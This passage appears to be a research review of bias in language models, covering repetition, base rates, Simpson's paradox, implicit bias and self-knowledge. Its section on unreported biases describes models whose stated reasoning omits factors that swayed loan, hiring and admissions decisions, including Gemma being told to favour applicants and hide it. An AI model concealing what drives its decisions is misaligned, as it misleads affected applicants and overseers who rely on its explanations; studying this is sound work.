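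Shapira and colleagues found a similar link inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less to users but also learned less from credible sources. Their general abilities remained largely intact. Both behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same mechanism for adopting claims from the prompt. If the models had a separate check on sources, removing the weights might have reduced deference without reducing learning from credible sources.

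### When the weaker source repeats itself

The ranking of sources no longer held when Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim. They set a government source against social media users, the least influential source, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The table gives the average change in preference compared with a single user making the claim once.

| Presentation of the social media claim | New evidence | Change in preference (points) |
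|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a separate copy of the table for each | A second source | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | A second source | 6.2 |
| One user, with two copies of the table | None | 30.0 |

A second copy of the table from the same user affected the models almost as much as a copy from someone new, while a second user without a second copy had little effect. With two copies, all 13 models preferred the social media claim to the government's, even when both copies came from one user. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, ignoring a second copy from the same user and giving two independent users somewhat more weight than one, regardless of the layout.

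This is the strongest experimental support for any of the five symptoms. The headings showed that both copies had the same source, and the models had already shown that they could use such headings. However, a simple mechanism could produce the effect. Each copy adds text that points to the same answer, which may raise that answer's probability. This mechanism is compatible with the theory, which concerns the missing correction.

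Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let "simple repetition" influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. In Fiedler's flatmate experiments, telling people to ignore repetition didn't help. If the models had only failed to notice the copies, the instruction should have helped more, so the problem is probably at least partly one of control. But the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought to compare the tables, and a reasoning model might do much better.

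Training worked better than instructions. Schuster and colleagues used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B as a teacher and trained another copy, the student, to match it. The teacher saw each table once, while the student saw both this prompt and a version with one table repeated. Training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's original preferences between sources. The second teaches it to give the same answer whether it sees a table once or twice.

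The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government bodies and social media users. In conflicts between a government source and a claim with no source, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

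This success doesn't show that the model gained a monitor, because the model may have learned to detect copies and discount them, or training may simply have reduced the influence of repeated text. The second would be a change in first-order processing, and would mean developers can reduce this bias without adding metacognition. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works on realistic documents, where the copies may be paraphrases and some of the repetition may be independent confirmation.

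### Whether repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Familiarity can also raise other ratings, such as how interesting or important the statement seems, a broader pattern called the mere exposure effect. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models for both effects.

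Bouleimen and colleagues had each model play a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed and 15 others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers did this with 100 statements, varying the surrounding posts, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

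| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which matches the illusory truth effect. It raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, so the mere exposure effect describes Qwen's results better. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and positive. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable effect on truth or importance and rated repeated statements as less interesting.

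For Gemma, repetition helped implausible statements most. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to the average ratings, where r is a statement's truth rating when it is new:

rating after repetition = r + 0.87 − 0.365 × (r − 4)

Repetition raised Gemma's rating of a statement from 2 to about 3.6, but raised a rating of 6 only to about 6.1. It therefore had its largest effect on claims that the model would otherwise have rated as false.

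The experiment compares statements that appeared five times with statements the model had never seen, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure. The models could also comment on posts or share them, and a model that had shared a statement several times while playing its role may have rated it higher to stay consistent with its own posts. The surrounding posts also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves did.

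Scholten and colleagues expect symptoms to vary in strength with a model's design and training. But if all language models lack the same metacognitive check, its absence alone can't explain why repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings by a full point and left GPT-5-nano's unchanged. Bouleimen and colleagues think that training decisions matter more than a model's size or family. They also cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which the stated beliefs of the larger GPT-5 shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. A model may therefore resist repetition and still be open to other kinds of influence.

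These experiments tested repetition in prompts. A model can look back at every copy in a prompt, but not at copies in its training text. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original. They predict, for example, that outdated advice from early in a pandemic could outweigh newer advice that fewer outlets report. Testing this would require training models on texts that differ only in how often a claim appears.

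### Base rates

Psychologists test for base-rate neglect by giving people evidence about a case and checking whether they also consider how common each possibility is. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem of this kind, in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised their estimate after learning that either the man or the woman had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

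Before hearing about the surgery, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude put it at 67%. Suppose that 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, and that the woman has just operated. Starting from GPT-4o's estimate, Bayes' rule gives

P(woman is the doctor | she operated) = (0.27 × 0.30) / (0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.01) = 92%

If the man had operated, the same calculation would give 99%. The base rate still matters a little, because a nurse might have performed the surgery.

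In at least 99% of trials, however, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. Replacing 0.01 with 0 in the formula makes the answer 100% for both the man and the woman, whatever the base rate. The models' final answers were close to 100%, and Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reason in a nearly Bayesian way. But a model that ignored the base rate would have given the same answer, so the problem barely tests base-rate neglect. A second version, with a pilot and a flight attendant, has the same weakness.

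The order of the questions affected Claude's answers. When Claude estimated the surgery rates first, it answered 100% in all 210 sessions, but when it estimated them last, it typically answered 95%, even though its own estimates implied 100%. Claude therefore used its belief about nurses more fully after writing it down. People showed the same kind of order effect, but a weaker one.

Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge someone else's reasoning. In the scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, people's median ratings of Person X were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this "Bayesian hypocrisy" because the models had just made Bayesian judgments of their own about the pilot.

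The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it seems, because the models' low ratings for accuracy fit their own estimates. The models believed that nurses never perform surgery, in which case both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. Pilot studies with butchers, firefighters and construction workers provide better evidence of inconsistency. People in other jobs also carve meat and pour concrete, so the base rates matter more, yet both models still condemned Person X. They judged Person X as harshly in the butcher case as in the doctor case, whereas human participants were more lenient in the butcher case. Post-training that discourages gender stereotypes could explain this even if the models understand base rates.

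The hospital problem also doesn't test base-rate neglect in the broader sense that Scholten and colleagues use, where a sample depends on a hidden condition. A closer test would be to ask a real model the two questions from their political parties example and check whether its preference changes with the wording.

Prompts that warn against bias don't reliably help with this kind of judgment. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on a group of judgment biases that included base-rate neglect, anchoring (sticking too closely to an initial number) and the sunk-cost effect. Debiasing prompts lowered accuracy on this group by 4.4 percentage points, although they greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list. The 4.4-point figure combines several biases, so the result for base-rate neglect alone could be different.

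Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias, and these were 97.8% accurate on average. The classifiers detected a difference between two instructions, so their accuracy is not evidence that the models could detect bias in their own answers.

### Popularity

Scholten and colleagues consider the bias toward popular options a particular problem in science, because a disproved theory may appear in many textbooks while only a few recent papers refute it. A model that favors whichever view is repeated most often could keep endorsing the old theory long after specialists have abandoned it.

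Schuster and colleagues tested a related effect by giving circulation figures for newspapers and follower counts for social media users. All 13 models tended to favour the more popular source. This gives the theory only limited support because the figures described the source's popularity, not how much had been written about the claim. A large readership can also be a reasonable but weak sign of reliability when nothing else distinguishes two newspapers.

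The repeated-table experiment is more relevant in one respect because it varied the amount of text separately from the number of supporters. Adding a second supporter had little effect unless the text also appeared twice. If training works similarly, long descriptions could help a theory more than wide agreement. But reading a prompt and learning from training text are different processes, so this is only a guess.

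To test this directly, researchers could invent two theories and train a model on many texts with weak arguments for one and a few texts with strong arguments for the other. They would then ask the model which theory has better support and, separately, ask it to compare individual arguments. A model that recognised the stronger arguments but still chose the theory with more text would show the failure that Scholten and colleagues predict. If the model couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, poor reasoning would be enough to explain its choice.

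### Groups and totals

Simpson's paradox is the sharpest test of whether models confuse levels of aggregation. In this invented example, some of 500 patients take a drug and the rest don't.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 160 of 200 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Old | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 170 of 250 (68%) | 105 of 250 (42%) |

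The drug seems to help overall, but patients in both age groups do worse with it. The totals are misleading because most of the people who took the drug were young, and young people recover more often anyway. Half the patients are young, so a fair comparison gives the two age groups equal weight. The recovery rate is then (80% + 20%) / 2 = 50% with the drug and (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% without it.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, included problems like this in CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of common errors in causal reasoning. They gave ten models more than 500 records per problem. In one condition the models had to answer from the raw data, and in the other they could first write a program to analyse it. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving full credit for identifying the third variable, describing the pattern within the groups and recognising that the totals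 were misleading. The table shows the percentage of available points that models earned on the Simpson's paradox problems.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 36.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Average of all ten | 30.6% | 40.8% |

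The stronger models improved greatly when they could use code, probably because much of their difficulty was with the calculations. Counting several hundred records without a program is hard, and failing at it is weak evidence about metacognition. Mistral-7B did worse with code because it often wrote programs that didn't work.

The easiest version of each question gave the model hints, naming the third variable and asking it to check for Simpson's paradox, while the hardest asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across all problem types in the benchmark, o4-mini's score with code fell from 56.7% on the easiest questions to 32.8% on the hardest. The theory would predict this drop for a model that can correct for a misleading sample but often doesn't notice that it should. However, the hardest questions also asked for less, so a model that gave a short, sensible answer could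 lose points for leaving out details that only the easier versions had requested.

Du and colleagues give two examples in which models relied on familiar associations instead of the data. In one, they asked models whether a drink was healthy, giving them the same data but naming the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, even when the data showed it was harmful.

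The other example used real data on research grants in the Netherlands, which showed no statistical evidence of bias against women within any field. All the models tested got it wrong. Some inferred gender bias from the raw percentages, while others wrongly identified Simpson's paradox. Because a model can also err by applying an unnecessary correction, a monitor that simply warned about misleading totals would cause some errors of its own.

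All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark also gave them the data directly, so it doesn't test whether models apply patterns from their training text at the wrong level.

### Whether more capable models are less biased

If bias comes mainly from limited ability, it should shrink as models improve. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, generated many variations of each, and analysed more than 2.8 million responses. The share of biased responses ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A model that answered at random would also choose the biased option some of the time, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates.

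Larger models were generally less biased, but most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models show this clearly because they belong to one family. The last column gives their results for representativeness bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Psychologists often use this bias to explain why people neglect base rates.

| Model | Biased responses, all eight biases | Biased responses, representativeness |
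|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.6% | 59.5% |

The overall results suggest that ability explains many cognitive biases, but representativeness looks like an exception. However, the answer key is doubtful for some of the representativeness questions. In one, a reader meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in smart clothes, and has to guess which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in smart clothes as biased, because either person could be the therapist. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, the clothes are evidence and the smartly dressed person is the better guess. Larger models may fail to improve on such questions because they use this evidence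 correctly.

Training can matter as much as size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model as large as Qwen2.5-32B, gave biased answers 20.0% of the time overall and 41.3% of the time on representativeness. Reasoning training didn't always help, though. On representativeness, a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave biased answers 58.3% of the time, compared with 49.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

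More detailed prompts reduced availability bias, the tendency to overrate events that come easily to mind, by up to 14.9 percentage points. But they increased overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's character for behaviour that has other causes. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra detail drew the models' attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

The decline in bias with size could still reflect better metacognition, since a more capable model might also monitor itself better. Knipper and colleagues did not measure monitoring, so their results can't separate its effect from that of task ability. In Cacioli's battery, however, larger models were not consistently better at withdrawing their wrong answers. If that pattern holds for the models in the bias study, the larger ones gave fewer biased answers mainly because they were better at the tasks.

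## Biases that models do not report

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide. Reading it might reveal a bias, such as counting an applicant's religion against her, but Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 that a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for unverbalised biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions, fairly or unfairly, without the model citing them as reasons.

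A model might not report a bias because it has not detected the influence, a metacognitive failure that also prevents it from correcting for the bias. But a model may also omit an influence that it could have reported.

### How to find an unreported influence

Most audits test factors that researchers already suspect, such as gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for candidate factors. For each task, their program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and, without access to the tested model's decisions, proposes factors that might sway a biased reader.

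For each factor, a language model then rewrites every application in two versions that should differ only in that factor. One version of a résumé might say "He/him" after the name and the other "She/her". Another model checks the rewrites and discards factors whose rewrites also change something else, which removed 42% of the candidate factors.

The tested model decides on both versions and explains itself each time. Pairs with the same decision say nothing about the factor's influence, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision flips. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts the version with the factor and rejects the other, and c the number with the opposite result. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be roughly equal and this statistic should be small:

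χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions flip, 70 in favour of the factor and 30 against it. The statistic is (70 − 30)² / 100 = 16, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 6 times in 100,000. The effect size is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors. With 100 factors, the threshold would be 0.05%, and the result in this example would still be significant.

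Finally, a language model checks the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If more than 30% of these responses cite the factor, the factor doesn't count as unverbalised. A response that calls the factor irrelevant counts as citing it, but one that only repeats a detail from the application doesn't. The program also applies the 30% limit earlier, to the tested model's reasoning about the original applications. The exact limit matters little, because most factors are cited either far more or far less often than that.

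Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on biases they had planted. They told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either hide this or state it openly. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, all in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

### What seven models left out

The main experiment covered hiring, loan approval and university admissions. In loan approval, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but decided that the other applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

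Another pair described a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged possible fraud because the income was far too high for a janitor. When it called him African American, the model cited his strong income and approved the loan. Each explanation seems plausible if read alone. One pair is weak evidence because a model can also change its answer at random, but ethnicity shifted this model's approvals by 6.0 points overall and appeared as a reason in only 1.7% of the responses with flipped decisions.

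The table gives the unverbalised biases in hiring, in percentage points. Ranges cover different ways of signalling the same trait, such as a pronoun or a first name. "None" means the model cited the factor too often for the bias to count as unverbalised, or showed no significant effect.

| Model | In favour of women | In favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none |
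| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, by 4.0 points, although the job didn't call for it.

Every unverbalised gender bias in the three tasks favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured the minority group. Copying stereotypes from training text would tend to produce the opposite. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training overcorrected, but they didn't compare models before and after it. They also tested only one job, in software engineering, so the preference for women might not extend to jobs such as nursing.

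Models cited most of the factors that the program proposed. Without Grok, the experiment covered 1,926 combinations of a model and a factor. The program excluded 1,554 of them because the model cited the factor too often, and another 323 because the effect wasn't significant, which left 49 unverbalised biases. Many of the cited factors were ordinary considerations such as seniority, and the program dropped most of them without establishing whether they changed any decisions, so 1,554 isn't a count of biases that the models admitted.

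Whether a model reports a factor can depend on the task. In loan approval, fluent English was an unverbalised bias in three models. In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the same factor shifted decisions by 21.5 points and that the reasoning cited it in 79% of responses.

Whether a bias goes unreported also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok had no unverbalised biases, largely because it mentioned demographics so often. But it often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The test counts this as citing the background even if it did affect the decision, so a model can pass simply by mentioning demographics often.

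### Direct questions and indirect tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people state when asked, from implicit bias, which people show when they do tasks in which they aren't asked about it. The best-known measure of implicit bias, the Implicit Association Test, records how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who sorts faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career" probably associates women more strongly with family than with career. Language models have no comparable reaction times, so researchers look for implicit bias in the content of their answers.

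Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a preprint that appeared in PNAS in 2025 under a new title, began with direct tests. GPT-4 did very well on them. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, for example, it said so 98% of the time. They then gave it lists of words and asked it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

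bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. When the labels were "black" and "white", a typical GPT-4 response gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", which scores 1. With "girl" and "boy", another response matched the stereotype for five of seven humanities subjects and five of seven sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

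Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having a model write short profiles of two people and then assign each a role. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. Across eight models, including Claude 3 Opus and LLaMA2Chat-70B, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared in the word lists and 19 in the decisions, though the decisions were less biased.

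These decisions show the opposite bias to the hiring results of Arcuschin and colleagues. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Bai and colleagues made the model choose who gets which role, and psychologists have found that such comparisons reveal implicit bias better than separate judgments. A model may slightly favour a Black applicant when it assesses one résumé at a time, yet give the white applicant the better job when it has to divide two jobs between them. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

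*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit bias more directly in six models. In the implicit test, a model filled two blanks in a sentence such as "___ is career as ___ is family" with names from a list of ten, five from each group. In the explicit test, it rated its agreement with the same sentence about men and women. GPT-4o made the stereotypical choice for occupations 97% of the time but agreed with the stereotype only 26% of the time.

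The gap is real for gender, but the two percentages aren't on the same scale. A model that picked two different names at random would make the stereotypical choice in

5/10 × 5/9 = 28%

of cases, and one that always picked a name from each group would do so in 50%. On race, the six models scored between 27% and 46%, which is no clear sign of a stereotype. The explicit test has no such floor, because a model can always answer "neutral". Models also didn't reject every stereotype when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the occupational ones 55% of the time.

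*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, avoids both names and forced choices. In each question, the model reads about two people and either chooses which of them has some trait or answers "Unknown", which is correct when the description doesn't settle the question. The description identifies each person's group with either a label or a cue. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer about someone labelled Muslim, but gave a stereotypical answer about someone who prays five times a day.

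Across eight open-weight models, the average bias score on unanswerable questions rose from 0.05 with labels to 0.31 with cues, on a scale where 1 means every answer was stereotypical. With irrelevant cues, such as a blue pen, the models almost always chose "Unknown". Reasonable inference can't explain the gap either. Wrinkles may be weak evidence of a poor memory, but the words "old man" are just as informative, and the models usually didn't draw that inference from them. They seem to have learned to be careful when a question names a group.

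### Whether alignment hides bias

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from such results, arguing that alignment, the part of post-training that fits a model to human preferences and values, teaches models to state unbiased views while biased associations continue to drive their decisions. They add that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. Their article is a commentary on existing experiments, including some of their own, so both claims depend on how good those experiments are.

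The dialect research they cite, by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), fits the first claim well. Models described African Americans positively when asked about them, but matched speakers of African American English with lower-status jobs than speakers of Standard American English who had said the same thing. The models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English of crimes.

This shows a gap, but not that alignment caused it. Testing that requires comparing models before and after alignment training. Zhao and colleagues did this by training Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on examples of harmless replies. Explicit bias fell almost to zero while implicit bias stayed about the same, which supports the claim for very small models. Their results for the largest Llama are harder to reconcile with it. The 405-billion-parameter base model scored 0.03 for explicit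 bias, but the post-trained version averaged 0.21 over the six stereotypes. The base model may have been worse at using the rating scale.

Alignment may also make implicit bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that a model paired the word "black" with negative words 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% afterwards, where 50% would be neutral. But when the prompt included racial names, the aligned model chose the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time. The paper suggests that without those names, the model processed "black" and "white" as colours, so its training about race had no effect.

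If so, the model isn't hiding a racial judgment, because it hasn't recognised that race is involved. GPT-4's perfect score with "black" and "white" would then also be less alarming than it looks, though Bai and colleagues still found a weaker bias against African and Arab names.

The unverbalised biases in hiring are the hardest to reconcile with the first claim. If the old associations still drove decisions after alignment, those biases should have favoured men and white applicants. They favoured women and Black applicants, so post-training may have introduced a new bias instead of hiding an old one.

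### Whether bias grows across generations

The evidence that implicit bias grows with model size comes mainly from association tests. Bai and colleagues found that larger models showed more bias in the word lists, but found no such trend in the models' decisions. Zhao and colleagues found that implicit bias in base Llama models rose with size and training data, to about 0.72 at 405 billion parameters. Part of this rise could reflect competence, because a model has to understand the task before it can reliably give stereotypical answers. A weak model that fills the blanks almost at random scores about 0.28.

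*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gives the claim some support. It tested seven models' associations with Straattaal, a form of Dutch street slang that draws on several languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were among the most biased and Qwen3-30B was hardly biased, but bias did not vary consistently with model size. Naming the ethnic groups made the models more biased and brought some of the larger ones close to the maximum score. If models held back whenever a prompt mentioned a group, naming the groups should have reduced the bias.

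Other results contradict the claim. In tests by Vedula and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest implicit bias of the open-weight models, at 0.39, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.33, and Mistral-7B scored 0.23. The newer commercial models scored much lower, at 0.10 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.09 for GPT-5-mini and 0.03 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5-mini often guessed when it should have answered "Unknown", but its guesses didn't consistently favor the stereotype, so most of its errors weren't biased.

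Reasoning can also reduce implicit bias, and most leading models now reason by default. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-list test on 15 stereotypes.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
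| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better, because Apsel and Jones changed only whether reasoning was on or off.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral, but people mostly write about causing bad things, so it picks up a negative association, while "restore" picks up a positive one. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any model. If it worked as a general check on where an impression came from, it should have weakened these associations as well as the social ones. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning lets a model apply the values it learned in post-training. That would be control over a particular kind of answer, but it wouldn't protect against biases that nobody trained the model to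 avoid.

Vedula and colleagues' results by group support the same conclusion. Gender, which researchers study most, had the lowest implicit bias of the six categories, and caste had the highest, averaging 0.60 in the open-weight models.

Bias therefore does not always grow with each generation of models. Larger models have stronger associations on some tests, and they also sorted invented groups more strongly in Wu and colleagues' job-assignment task. But among Knipper and colleagues' 45 models, the larger ones were less prone to cognitive biases, and the commercial models in *ImplicitBBQ* were the least biased. A fair test would give successive models from the same developer the same questions, with the same reasoning settings.

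### Whether models know how they decide

All this might suggest that models have no idea what influences them. Experiments with less sensitive decisions suggest otherwise. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a way to measure how well people know their own priorities. Someone first makes a series of choices, such as between homes that differ in size and price, and then says how much each attribute mattered. Researchers estimate the true weights from the choices, for example by fitting

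P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wₖ(Aₖ − Bₖ)))

where Aₖ and Bₖ are the two homes' values on attribute k, and wₖ is its weight. The closer the stated weights are to the fitted ones, the better the person knows what drove the choices.

In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer gave this test to language models and 436 people, using homes with six attributes. GPT-4o described its weights less accurately than people did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people, so this ability seems fairly new.

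The newer models could have produced this result without observing their own decisions. A model might choose homes as a typical buyer would and then describe what typical buyers want, and its description would match its choices. Knowledge of typical buyers can't explain the correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found for GPT-4o in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), because they had trained the model to use randomly chosen weights and asked about them in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier choices. Practice at reporting weights also improved reports about weights the researchers hadn't trained, raising the correlation between stated and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Researchers dispute whether this amounts to introspection, and Liu and colleagues find that studies disagree about how much usable self-knowledge models have.

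Accurate weights can also coexist with an unreported bias. Suppose a hiring model's true weights are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 8 for five qualifications and 2 for gender. If it reports 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 0, the correlation between the true and reported weights is 0.99, even though it reports no weight for gender, the one influence an auditor wants to know about. The biases Arcuschin and colleagues found were about this small compared with the effect of an applicant's qualifications. The housing test also listed every attribute and asked about each one, whereas in a chain of thought the model decides what to mention.

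### What silence can mean

A model may fail to cite a factor that influenced its decision for any of three reasons, only the first of which is a failure of monitoring. It may be unaware of the influence, meaning it has no signal that the factor changed its decision. It may have such a signal but not report it because nothing prompted it to. Or it may have learned in post-training to avoid the subject.

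*Aligned but Blind* is the best evidence that models are unaware of their biases, although it concerns whether the model recognised race in the prompt, not whether it noticed an effect on its answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) offers some evidence that models are aware of a bias but do not report it. After ChatGPT had sorted a list of words between "Sara" and "John", a follow-up prompt was enough for it to point out the bias in its own associations. But by then the list was in the conversation, where any reader could have spotted the pattern, so the follow-up does not show that ChatGPT had noticed the bias while producing the list.

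Learned reticence is a plausible reason for models not to mention race and religion, since developers train them to be careful about both. It doesn't explain why they also leave out tone, which isn't a sensitive topic. Gemma 3 27B approved formally worded loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often than casual ones, but cited tone in only 2.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. The planted biases show that a model can also conceal an influence it has been told about, because Gemma's own prompt instructed it to favour some applicants.

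Three tests could help to separate the explanations:

| Test | No awareness | Awareness without a report | Learned reticence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to predict which decisions would flip if one detail changed | It does no better than another model with the same information | It does better than the other model | It does better, unless it also avoids the subject here |
| Compare a sensitive factor with a neutral one that has an equal effect | It omits both | It omits both but names them when asked | It omits mainly the sensitive one |
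| Compare the model's reasoning before and after post-training | It omits the factor both times | It omits the factor both times | It omits the factor only afterwards |

The first test needs a new conversation, so that the model can't work out the answer from its earlier decisions. A model could also pass by silently making both decisions and comparing them, a weakness the test shares with Binder and colleagues' test of self-prediction.

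## Whether added monitoring and control reduce bias

If weak monitoring and control let a bias persist, strengthening them should reduce it, even when the model's training text and its ability at the task stay the same. Interventions are therefore the most direct test of the theory of metacognitive myopia. In many experiments, models reportedly become less biased after they reflect on their answers. But reflection can lower a bias score without any monitoring, for example by making the model decline to choose more often or by letting it reason at greater length.

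### What a review fixes and what it breaks

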